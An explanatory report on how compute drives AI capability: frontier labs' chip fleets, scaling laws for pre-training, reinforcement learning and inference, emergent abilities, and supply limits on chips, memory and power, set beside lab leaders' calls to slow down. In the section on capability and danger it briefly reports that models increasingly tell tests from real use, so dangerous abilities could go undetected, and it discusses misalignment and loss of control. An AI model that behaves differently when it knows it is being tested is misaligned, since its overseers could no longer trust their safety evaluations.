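# Hardware scaling, dangerous AI capabilities, and whether AI labs act on their own warnings

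## Compute, chips and the two questions in dispute

AI companies train and run large models on specialized chips, often many thousands at a time. The models have improved partly because the companies keep using more chips, which gives them more computing power, or "compute". Many researchers, and the heads of some of these companies, warn that powerful enough models could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or lose control of them.

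In September 2026 several of those company heads called for slower progress while their own companies kept adding compute. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace" of capability gains. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both endorsed the call, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments had risen from about $55 billion to about $265.6 billion in six months.

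People tend to conflate two questions. The technical question is whether more hardware produces dangerous abilities, and if so, whether it does so quickly. The question about conduct is whether the labs pursue those abilities despite the concern they express.

The answers are independent, because whether someone acts consistently depends on what he believes chips will do, even if he is wrong. A chief executive might believe that more chips lead straight to dangerous models, tell the public so, and then order more chips to build a stronger model. If he is wrong, and nearly all progress comes from better training methods, his order adds little danger. He has still acted against his stated belief, and his critics can fairly ask why.

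Now suppose instead that hardware drives most of the progress and that every lab head sincerely believes their own warnings. Each might still buy chips, perhaps because they think that if their lab stopped alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. The dangerous abilities would then arrive just as fast as if the lab heads were insincere. So one can't infer whether Altman is sincere from a study of how models improve with compute, or infer from a list of broken promises that a bigger data center makes a model better at hacking. The technical answer does affect how seriously to judge the labs' conduct, since buying chips against one's own warnings is worse if the warnings are right.

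Whether the labs are acting on their own warnings also depends on what their heads asked for. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training. Outlook India reported that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public release. These are quite different slowdowns, and a large chip order doesn't flatly contradict either.

Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of the chips it switched on in the autumn of 2026 probably reflect decisions from 2025. Contracts signed after the essay are better evidence. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that the company began signing agreements for a new data center program around the end of September, including a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion before interest. But *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails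 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported at the end of November that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training.

### Counting compute

Compute can mean a speed or a total, and the two are easy to confuse. The number of chips a lab has indicates its speed, which is how many operations it can perform each second, while the total is how many operations a particular job took. The total is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 0.3. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, which relates to FLOP as miles per hour relates to miles.

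Labs use many kinds of chip, so analysts need a common unit of speed. Epoch AI, a research organization, uses the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates this by dividing a chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers (a coarse format that lets chips work faster) by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion FLOP per second, so it counts as about 0.66 of an H100. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5. An Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic held roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 470,000 H100-equivalents.

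Rated speed is the speed on paper. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and the fraction of the rated speed that a job really achieves is its utilization. With that, anyone can convert chips and days into total FLOP:

total FLOP = number of chips × rated FLOP per second × seconds × utilization

Suppose a lab trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 100 days, and assume a utilization of 30%. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

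10,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.30 ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The 30% utilization is an assumption, and the total is proportional to it. At 40%, the total would be 6.8 × 10²⁵. An H100 runs at about half the speed on 16-bit numbers, so a run in that format at the same utilization would reach about half the total. Published estimates of training compute can easily differ by a factor of two for reasons like these.

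The same calculation for OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, gives roughly 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days. But OpenAI doesn't devote its whole fleet to one model, and how a lab uses its chips matters for both questions.

*Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model. *Inference compute* is what a finished model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. *Research compute* covers all the experiments, trial runs and final training runs a lab uses to develop models. Training compute is therefore part of research compute, and often the smaller part. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A model's published training compute can therefore leave out most of the compute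 used to develop it.

Research and inference sometimes overlap. When Claude writes code for Anthropic's own researchers, the chips are running inference, but the purpose is research. Tom's Hardware's breakdown of Anthropic's accounts groups this internal use with training. Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and, by the outlet's estimate, at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use.

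Besides serving customers, a lab with more chips can use the extra inference compute to get more out of a model it has already trained. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which developers let a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. It reports particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

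It is hard to infer a company's intent from its chip orders, because the same chip can be used at different times to serve customers, train a successor model or run safety tests. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Still, its accounts are evidence against the idea that it buys chips only to keep up with customer demand. The company reports that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, yet about two-thirds of its compute spending went to uses other than serving customers.

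### Capability and danger

Answering the technical question of whether compute produces dangerous abilities requires a measure of ability. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models score near zero and later ones score near the maximum, and scores at either extreme don't show which models are more capable.

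A capability index gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the example that matters most here. Its statistical model gives each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how sharply scores rise as models improve, and gives each AI model a capability, C. The predicted score on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope were 0.1 and the difficulty 140, to use invented numbers, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 73% and a model at 160 about 88%. Epoch AI's analysts estimate all these values together from the available test results. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the index can rank two models that never took the same test.

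The scale is a convention, like the Celsius scale, so a model at 150 is not meaningfully 7% better than a model at 140. A single score also hides unevenness. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert science questions but still make mistakes when counting the objects in a picture.

A *dangerous capability* is, more narrowly, an ability that could cause large-scale harm, either through misuse or through loss of control of the system that has it. The two standard examples of misuse are biological weapons and hacking, and the evidence for them differs in kind. On biology, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. This is weaker evidence than a demonstration that they would, though it is hard to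 see how anyone could run the decisive test. On hacking, security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in their operations. In these cases the models assist human attackers, which is still some way from running a major attack by themselves.

Loss of control requires both a dangerous ability and a tendency to do things nobody asked for, which researchers call misalignment. A system that can break into computers does no harm on its own initiative without that tendency. More compute might increase the ability without affecting the tendency, or it might change both.

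So a rise in the index is only indirect evidence of a rise in danger. General ability probably carries over to hacking to some extent, since hacking is largely programming and persistence, but a model's hacking skill could grow faster or slower than its overall score. Measuring the dangerous ability directly would be better, but this has become harder. Bengio and colleagues note that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

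### The frontier labs and their chips

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Epoch AI tracks five of them. Its estimates of the total compute each used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025 are as follows.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
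| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Parent company, SpaceX |

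The estimate for OpenAI is more reliable than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its fleet, and Epoch AI gets nearly the same figure for the end of 2025 (1.64 million) from the company's reported cloud spending. The Anthropic figure rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or late growth in the year could explain the gap, but nobody outside the companies can be sure.

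OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment, compared with $321.4 billion in signed leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). This may be changing a little. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centers, although outside partners are to supply the buildings and power, and Anthropic is to lease the computing capacity. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators in late September, but Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*.

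Anthropic rents computing capacity, but it mostly can't leave its contracts at will, which limits how much renting would ease a slowdown. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach. Its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, is easier to leave, since after early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

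Google and Meta mostly own their chips, though Google also rents some from SpaceX. Both companies use them for much besides frontier models, including running advertising systems and, in Google's case, serving cloud customers such as Anthropic. They can move chips to or from their AI labs without signing anything an outsider would see, which is why the ranges for those two labs are so wide.

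## How more compute makes a model more capable

A lab can use its chips to improve a model at three points: when the model first learns to predict text, when it trains on problems with checkable answers, and when it works on a user's task after training. More compute helps at each point, but by very different amounts. Extra compute on users' tasks also costs money every time someone uses the model.

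### Pre-training

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens.

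The classic formula for how this error falls comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted this to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms, which together make up the reducible error, are the error added by having too small a model and too little training text. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the training runs.

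Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments, so the compute C is roughly 6ND. On a fixed budget, a lab that doubles the size of the model has to halve the text. The loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If one puts those into the formula, both penalties turn out to shrink at the same rate:

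reducible error ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The published exponents were about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so the combined exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 ≈ 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30%, since 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70. The next tenfold increase cuts about 30% of what remains. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute.

Those constants were somewhat off. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of a published chart and refitted the formula, getting exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658. With these exponents, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute, less than the original fit implied. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had also rounded its exponents.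 The original fit implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, which was a sign of trouble because the team had used 20 for its own model, Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20.

These gains look small in the raw loss. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, should have a loss of about 1.97 under the corrected constants, of which 1.82 is irreducible. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to about 1.92 and raise the probability that the model typically gives to the right token from about 13.9% to 14.6%. Presumably no one would pay ten times as much for that if better prediction didn't also bring other abilities.

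Lower loss does seem to make a model more capable. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but was a quarter of the size and trained on over four times as much text. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Its lower loss came from a better balance of size and data, not from more compute, but still carried over to exam questions.

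The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is now mostly of historical interest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A lab that expects millions of users would rather train a smaller model for longer, because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

The general approach has lasted better. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how the company fitted a scaling law to a series of small models to check that its new pre-training methods needed less compute than its old ones. Researchers are still adjusting the formula. A version in *Skaling* (2026) predicts larger models with about a third of the error of Hoffmann's on one set of training runs, though it is hardly more accurate at the farthest extrapolation. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that setting up and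 fitting these curves differently can lead to significantly different conclusions. The 30% and 34% figures are best read as about a third, for models of that era.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a pre-trained model. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave a model 512 problems at each training step and had it attempt each one 16 times, writing up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. Over 200 steps, that comes to about 1.6 million attempts. A lab can scale this up with more steps, more attempts per problem or longer attempts.

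Labs at first used little compute for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used 100,000 chip-hours of it on its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. Labs then increased the amount quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model.

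Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 chip-hours working out what such increases buy. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours, and it closely matched the next 50,000. But the ceiling depended on the method. Doing the calculations in the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%, which more chips alone would not have done.

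The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that scaling up reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, as compute increases roughly a hundredfold. Giving the model 100 times more compute to answer with raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slower rate, getting from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training. A later OpenAI chart, which runs from o1 to o3, roughly fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

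Earlier work suggests that using 1,000 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as using 100 times more pre-training compute, which is roughly the increase from each GPT model to the next, up to GPT-4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, so Ord concludes that it would need a millionfold increase to match one such jump. Ord attributes this to how little the model learns from each attempt. In pre-training, every token provides feedback, while in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single right-or-wrong score.

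If so, the early gains looked cheap only because labs started with almost no reinforcement learning. Raising it from 1% of pre-training compute to 10% adds about 9% to the total training bill. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total bill by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading labs were approaching that point, and that xAI (now SpaceXAI) had perhaps reached it with Grok 4.

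The arithmetic is correct, but the millionfold figure is less certain than it looks. In an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord wrote that increasing inference compute tenfold often does as much as increasing pre-training compute by three to ten times. With that range, the same calculation could give anything from 10,000-fold to 100-millionfold. OpenAI had also removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the scale.

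Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies directly to Ord. It agrees that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, this is frequently more efficient than further reinforcement learning. But it says that the data are limited and that labs have probably become much more efficient at reinforcement learning since o1 and o3. That is plausible, because Khatri and colleagues reached higher ceilings with better methods. The reply also points out that reinforcement learning can enable tasks that the model could not do before with any amount of thinking, and Ord's exchange rate has no meaning for those tasks.

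Measurements from 2026 support the shape of Ord's curve more than his exchange rate. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, testing 36 combinations of the two. Until the curve flattened, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about the same amount to the score. Meta reports a similar pattern on Muse Spark's training problems, along with smooth gains on problems the model had not seen. This is the kind of progress Ord describes, in which equal gains require ever larger increases in compute.

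Shen and colleagues found that models with more pre-training improved faster under reinforcement learning. The best share of compute to give reinforcement learning also grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for one model of 20 million parameters. A lab that scales up pre-training and reinforcement learning together should therefore get more out of reinforcement learning than any one model's training curve suggests. These were tiny models playing chess, although the researchers saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model that did mathematics.

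Nobody has shown that such curves can be trusted far beyond the data they were fitted to. Cheng and colleagues fitted theirs to the first 200 steps of training and then continued to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The predictions held up well in mathematics, the main subject of the training, and less well in coding and planning. One of their two models kept improving at a steady rate while the other began to level off. Since these errors appeared before compute had doubled, a forecast across a millionfold increase deserves little confidence, whether it predicts large gains or small ones.

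### Inference

A lab can also leave the model as it is and let it reason for longer before it answers, which is called inference scaling. Ord attributes most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to this. Reinforcement learning made them somewhat better at a given length of answer, but they gained more from being able to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in his example. By early 2026 many developers had adopted inference scaling, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

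Another option is to let the model try repeatedly. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

More compute lets a model try a problem more times. If it has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. This helps only if someone can tell which try succeeded. A programmer can run tests on a hundred versions of a program and keep one that passes, but it's much harder to know which of a hundred business plans to keep.

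Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually made their models better at solving mathematics problems on the first try but worse at solving them within 1,024 tries. The training had apparently made the models favor fewer approaches and try others less often, including some that occasionally worked. But on a set of puzzles called BoxNet, one model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries.

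If the original model's chance of solving a BoxNet puzzle had been 3.8% per try for every puzzle, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 tries each. It solved about a third, so its chance per try on most of the others must have been well below 1%. Some of the puzzles it did solve probably took hundreds of tries, and a tester who allowed only ten per puzzle would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't solve them.

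Labs can also run many copies of a model in parallel. Muse Spark has a "Contemplating" mode in which several agents reason at the same time and work together on a problem. Meta reports that the model scored 58% in this mode on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Ten agents working at once use about as much compute as one agent that thinks for ten times as long, but the user waits much less.

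Inference differs most from training in how its cost grows with use. A lab pays once to train a model and can spread that cost over all its users. If the model needs 30 times as much reasoning to get its best results, the lab pays roughly 30 times as much for every answer, and the total grows with the number of customers. Meta evidently worries about this, because it penalized long thinking during Muse Spark's reinforcement learning. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further.

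In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI questions how long the burden lasts, because the dollar cost of reaching any given level of ability falls rapidly. That is a good point about last year's abilities, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants today's best results, which may still need the most inference.

Returns to inference compute probably diminish as well. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes that performance depends on the product of training and inference compute, so doubling one and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. Under this assumption, a lab would need exponentially more inference compute for steady gains, just as with training compute. The paper allows that very large amounts of inference compute might have a different kind of effect.

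A lab can avoid paying for extra inference at every use by training its next model on the results. It pays for a lot of inference once, and the next model learns to get the same results with less. Ord mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained o3 with the help of many runs of o1, though he presents this as speculation.

### From lower error to new abilities

What people outside the labs want to know is which tasks a model will be able to do, and neither the loss nor an average score answers that directly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If the model's chance of getting each step right improves steadily, its chance of finishing the task does not:

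| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who measured only finished tasks would see almost nothing for a long time and then a leap.

Researchers call abilities that seem to arrive this way "emergent", and they disagree about whether the leap is real. Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to the pattern in 2022 with a collection of tasks on which smaller models scored about as well as guessing and larger ones suddenly did much better. They concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models couldn't have predicted these abilities. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the leaps came largely from the scoring. Many tests give credit only when an answer is exactly right, and when they gave partial credit, the improvement looked smooth.

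Schaeffer and his colleagues are probably right about many of the leaps, and the table above illustrates their argument. But it is less reassuring than it sounds, because most real tasks don't give partial credit either. A burglar who has steadily improved at the first 19 steps of opening a safe is no threat until he manages the twentieth. Partial credit also works as an early warning only if someone knows in advance which steps to measure.

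Reinforcement learning may do more than improve each step a little. On easy chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that it mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move into the model's top three choices from a starting probability below 5%, though it also strengthened wrong moves. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of one trained model's answers used an approach that had not appeared in the original model's 16 tries at the same problem, though the original might have found the same approach with more tries. Both studies show that training can make common what was previously so rare that an ordinary test would miss it, but neither shows an ability coming from nothing.

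Loss can predict performance well when a test is neither too easy nor too hard. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, ranking the models by pre-training loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by puzzle score after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. They fitted this relationship on puzzles of intermediate difficulty. They left the hardest group out of their overall scores because the models rarely solved those puzzles.

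Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which presents the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. A score near zero gives little indication of how far a model has to go, so they suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. If so, models would master those benchmarks sooner than the estimates implied.

They also found that a model's overall capability sometimes predicted particular skills poorly. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. The researchers took this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things. A formula that contains only compute, model size and data cannot account for such choices.

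A scaling law can therefore give a decent estimate of how far average error will fall if a lab uses more compute with the same methods and similar data. It can't predict when a particular ability will appear, how well the model will do on unfamiliar kinds of task, or how much a new training method will change the curve. It also can't predict misalignment, which the loss doesn't measure. A lab that wants early warning of a specific ability has to test for it, and should give the model far more than a handful of tries.

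## Where the added compute comes from and what could slow it

Each tenfold increase in pre-training compute removes only about a third of a model's reducible error, so steady improvement requires very fast growth in compute. The labs have sustained that growth so far. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models grew 4 to 5 times a year up to May 2024, and the pace seems to have held for at least another year. In Epoch AI's list of notable models, GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020 and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in July 2025. That is 1,600 times as much, or growth of 4.2 times a year.

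Better chips alone explain little of this increase. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the gain in price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys, at about 30% a year. Over the five years between those two models, a lab that had kept its training budget at the GPT-3 level would have ended up with a bit under 4 times the compute instead of 1,600 times. The other factor of about 400 came mostly from spending more, both on extra chips and on using them for longer.

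### What makes a training run bigger

Epoch AI measured how fast the main factors in a run's compute have grown for frontier models since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | about 27% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Together, the factors account for growth of about 3.6 times a year. This is less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack one or more of the figures. Utilization may also have improved by 10% a year, but only 22 models have estimates. The speed of each chip has risen faster than price-performance because faster chips also cost more.

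Labs can't keep lengthening their training runs. A very long run does worse than one that starts later with better chips and methods, and Epoch AI estimates that runs beyond about nine months stop being worthwhile. If the trend since 2020 continues, frontier models will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If nothing made up for it, annual growth in training compute would then fall from 4.2 times to roughly 3 times. A lab could compensate by adding chips or by giving training a larger share of its existing compute. Epoch AI thought this reallocation could keep training compute growing 5 times a year for another year or two, even if a lab's total compute grew more slowly.

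### OpenAI's fleet and the world's

OpenAI's power disclosures give the clearest record of how one lab's whole fleet has grown. Epoch AI converted the power into chips:

| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | about 100,000 | 2.0 kilowatts |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | about 400,000 | 1.5 kilowatts |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | about 1.7 million | 1.1 kilowatts |

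OpenAI's power use rose 9.5-fold in two years and its compute rose 17-fold. Most of the growth therefore came from using more electricity, and the remaining factor of 1.8 came from newer chips that do more work per watt. The efficiency gain is partly an assumption, because Epoch AI had to guess which Nvidia chips OpenAI was using. Under OpenAI's 2026 budget, most of the growth in compute likewise comes from spending more. The budget triples and each dollar buys 30% more compute, which gives about 3.9 times the compute.

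OpenAI could grow this fast partly because it was taking a larger share of the world's chips. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 12 to 16 million of them were probably running, depending on how long installation takes. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the running chips, and the five frontier labs together probably had less than half. Much of the rest presumably ran recommendation systems, open-weight models, image generators and other AI products.

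That leaves the labs room to grow, but not for long. Epoch AI supposes that two labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have 20% of the world's AI compute between them and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. After t years their share is:

20% × (4/3)^t

That share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. All five labs together start from nearly half, so if they all grew this fast, their combined share would reach 100% in about two and a half years. After that, their combined compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

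The world's total compute may not keep tripling either. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year. If price-performance improves by 30% a year, they can buy about 2.2 times as much new compute each year as the year before. A tenfold increase takes a lab 20 months if its compute quadruples each year, but almost three years if it grows by a factor of 2.2.

If compute per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, AI capital spending would have to roughly triple every year to keep quadrupling the world's compute (4 / 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product, and two more triplings would take it to about 9%. Epoch AI thinks growth this fast would be feasible only if AI itself dramatically sped up the economy.

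The date at which the two labs can no longer increase their share of the world's compute depends heavily on how fast they and the world's total grow. If the world's total grew 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the labs would need over five years to double their share. Progress wouldn't stop once their share peaked, because chips would still improve and even flat spending would add to the stock of compute for years.

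### Lead times and power

Large orders take longer to fill than small ones. Epoch AI estimated what a lab has to wait for at each level of spending:

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
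| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to a project's lead time, though it allows that the effect could be much smaller. It argues that investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, so longer lead times would slow further spending. This would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030, when the trend would otherwise bring it, to about 2035. But lead times can also shrink. xAI finished Colossus, a data center with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years.

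In 2026 the labs committed to more compute before they knew whether their earlier purchases had paid off. OpenAI's compute spending had been growing about 2.2 times a year when Epoch AI made its estimate, and the company then tripled its budget. Duprey (2026), in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*, reports that Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centers, has sold nearly all its output for 2027 and that customers are now booking 2028. So far, longer lead times have apparently made buyers commit even earlier.

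Power could become a harder limit. If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach about 51 gigawatts at the end of 2028, roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. OpenAI forecasts slower growth. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and to reach 12, its capacity would have to multiply by 2.5 each year.

Single sites have grown more slowly than whole fleets. Human Progress quotes a study of over 500 AI supercomputers that found their power needs doubled every year. On that trend, the largest would need 9 gigawatts in 2030. The largest American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, so a lab that wants several gigawatts in 2029 has to arrange the supply now. The gas generators that Anthropic reportedly ordered in September 2026 may mean it doubts the grid will supply enough in time.

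### Memory and packaging

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast form of the DRAM found in ordinary computers. Factories join the two in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from March 2026 that packaging and this memory, not the processors, were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

Memory was still in short supply in late 2026. Duprey reports that Micron had committed over 75% of its shipments for fiscal 2027 and that its managers couldn't see when supply would catch up with demand. Infobae's *Me parece genial que la gente experimente en casa* (2026) cites Counterpoint Research's estimate that the industry would have to raise output by 12% a year in 2026 and 2027 to end the shortage, but current plans would raise it by 7.5%. It also cites Nikkei Asia's estimate that the main manufacturers will be able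 to meet only about 60% of demand in late 2027.

Those two estimates are hard to reconcile, because two years of 7.5% growth instead of 12% would leave output only about 8% short. Prices suggest a serious shortage whichever is right. Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026) reports that Altman guessed in November that DRAM prices had risen five- to sevenfold, and that SK Hynix thinks the shortage could last until 2030. New memory factories take years to reach full production.

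The labs are better placed than most buyers to get memory, because memory makers give data centers priority. The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* reports that long-term deals with cloud companies and with projects such as OpenAI's Stargate have reserved much of the world's output. Makers of phones, PCs and game consoles therefore run short first. Still, Altman said that memory, rack assembly, data center capacity and the occasional unexpected part had held OpenAI back at times.

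Scarcity also raises the price of compute. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% that year. For a lab that pays market rates, that increase would roughly cancel a year's gain in performance per dollar.

### Money and overlapping forecasts

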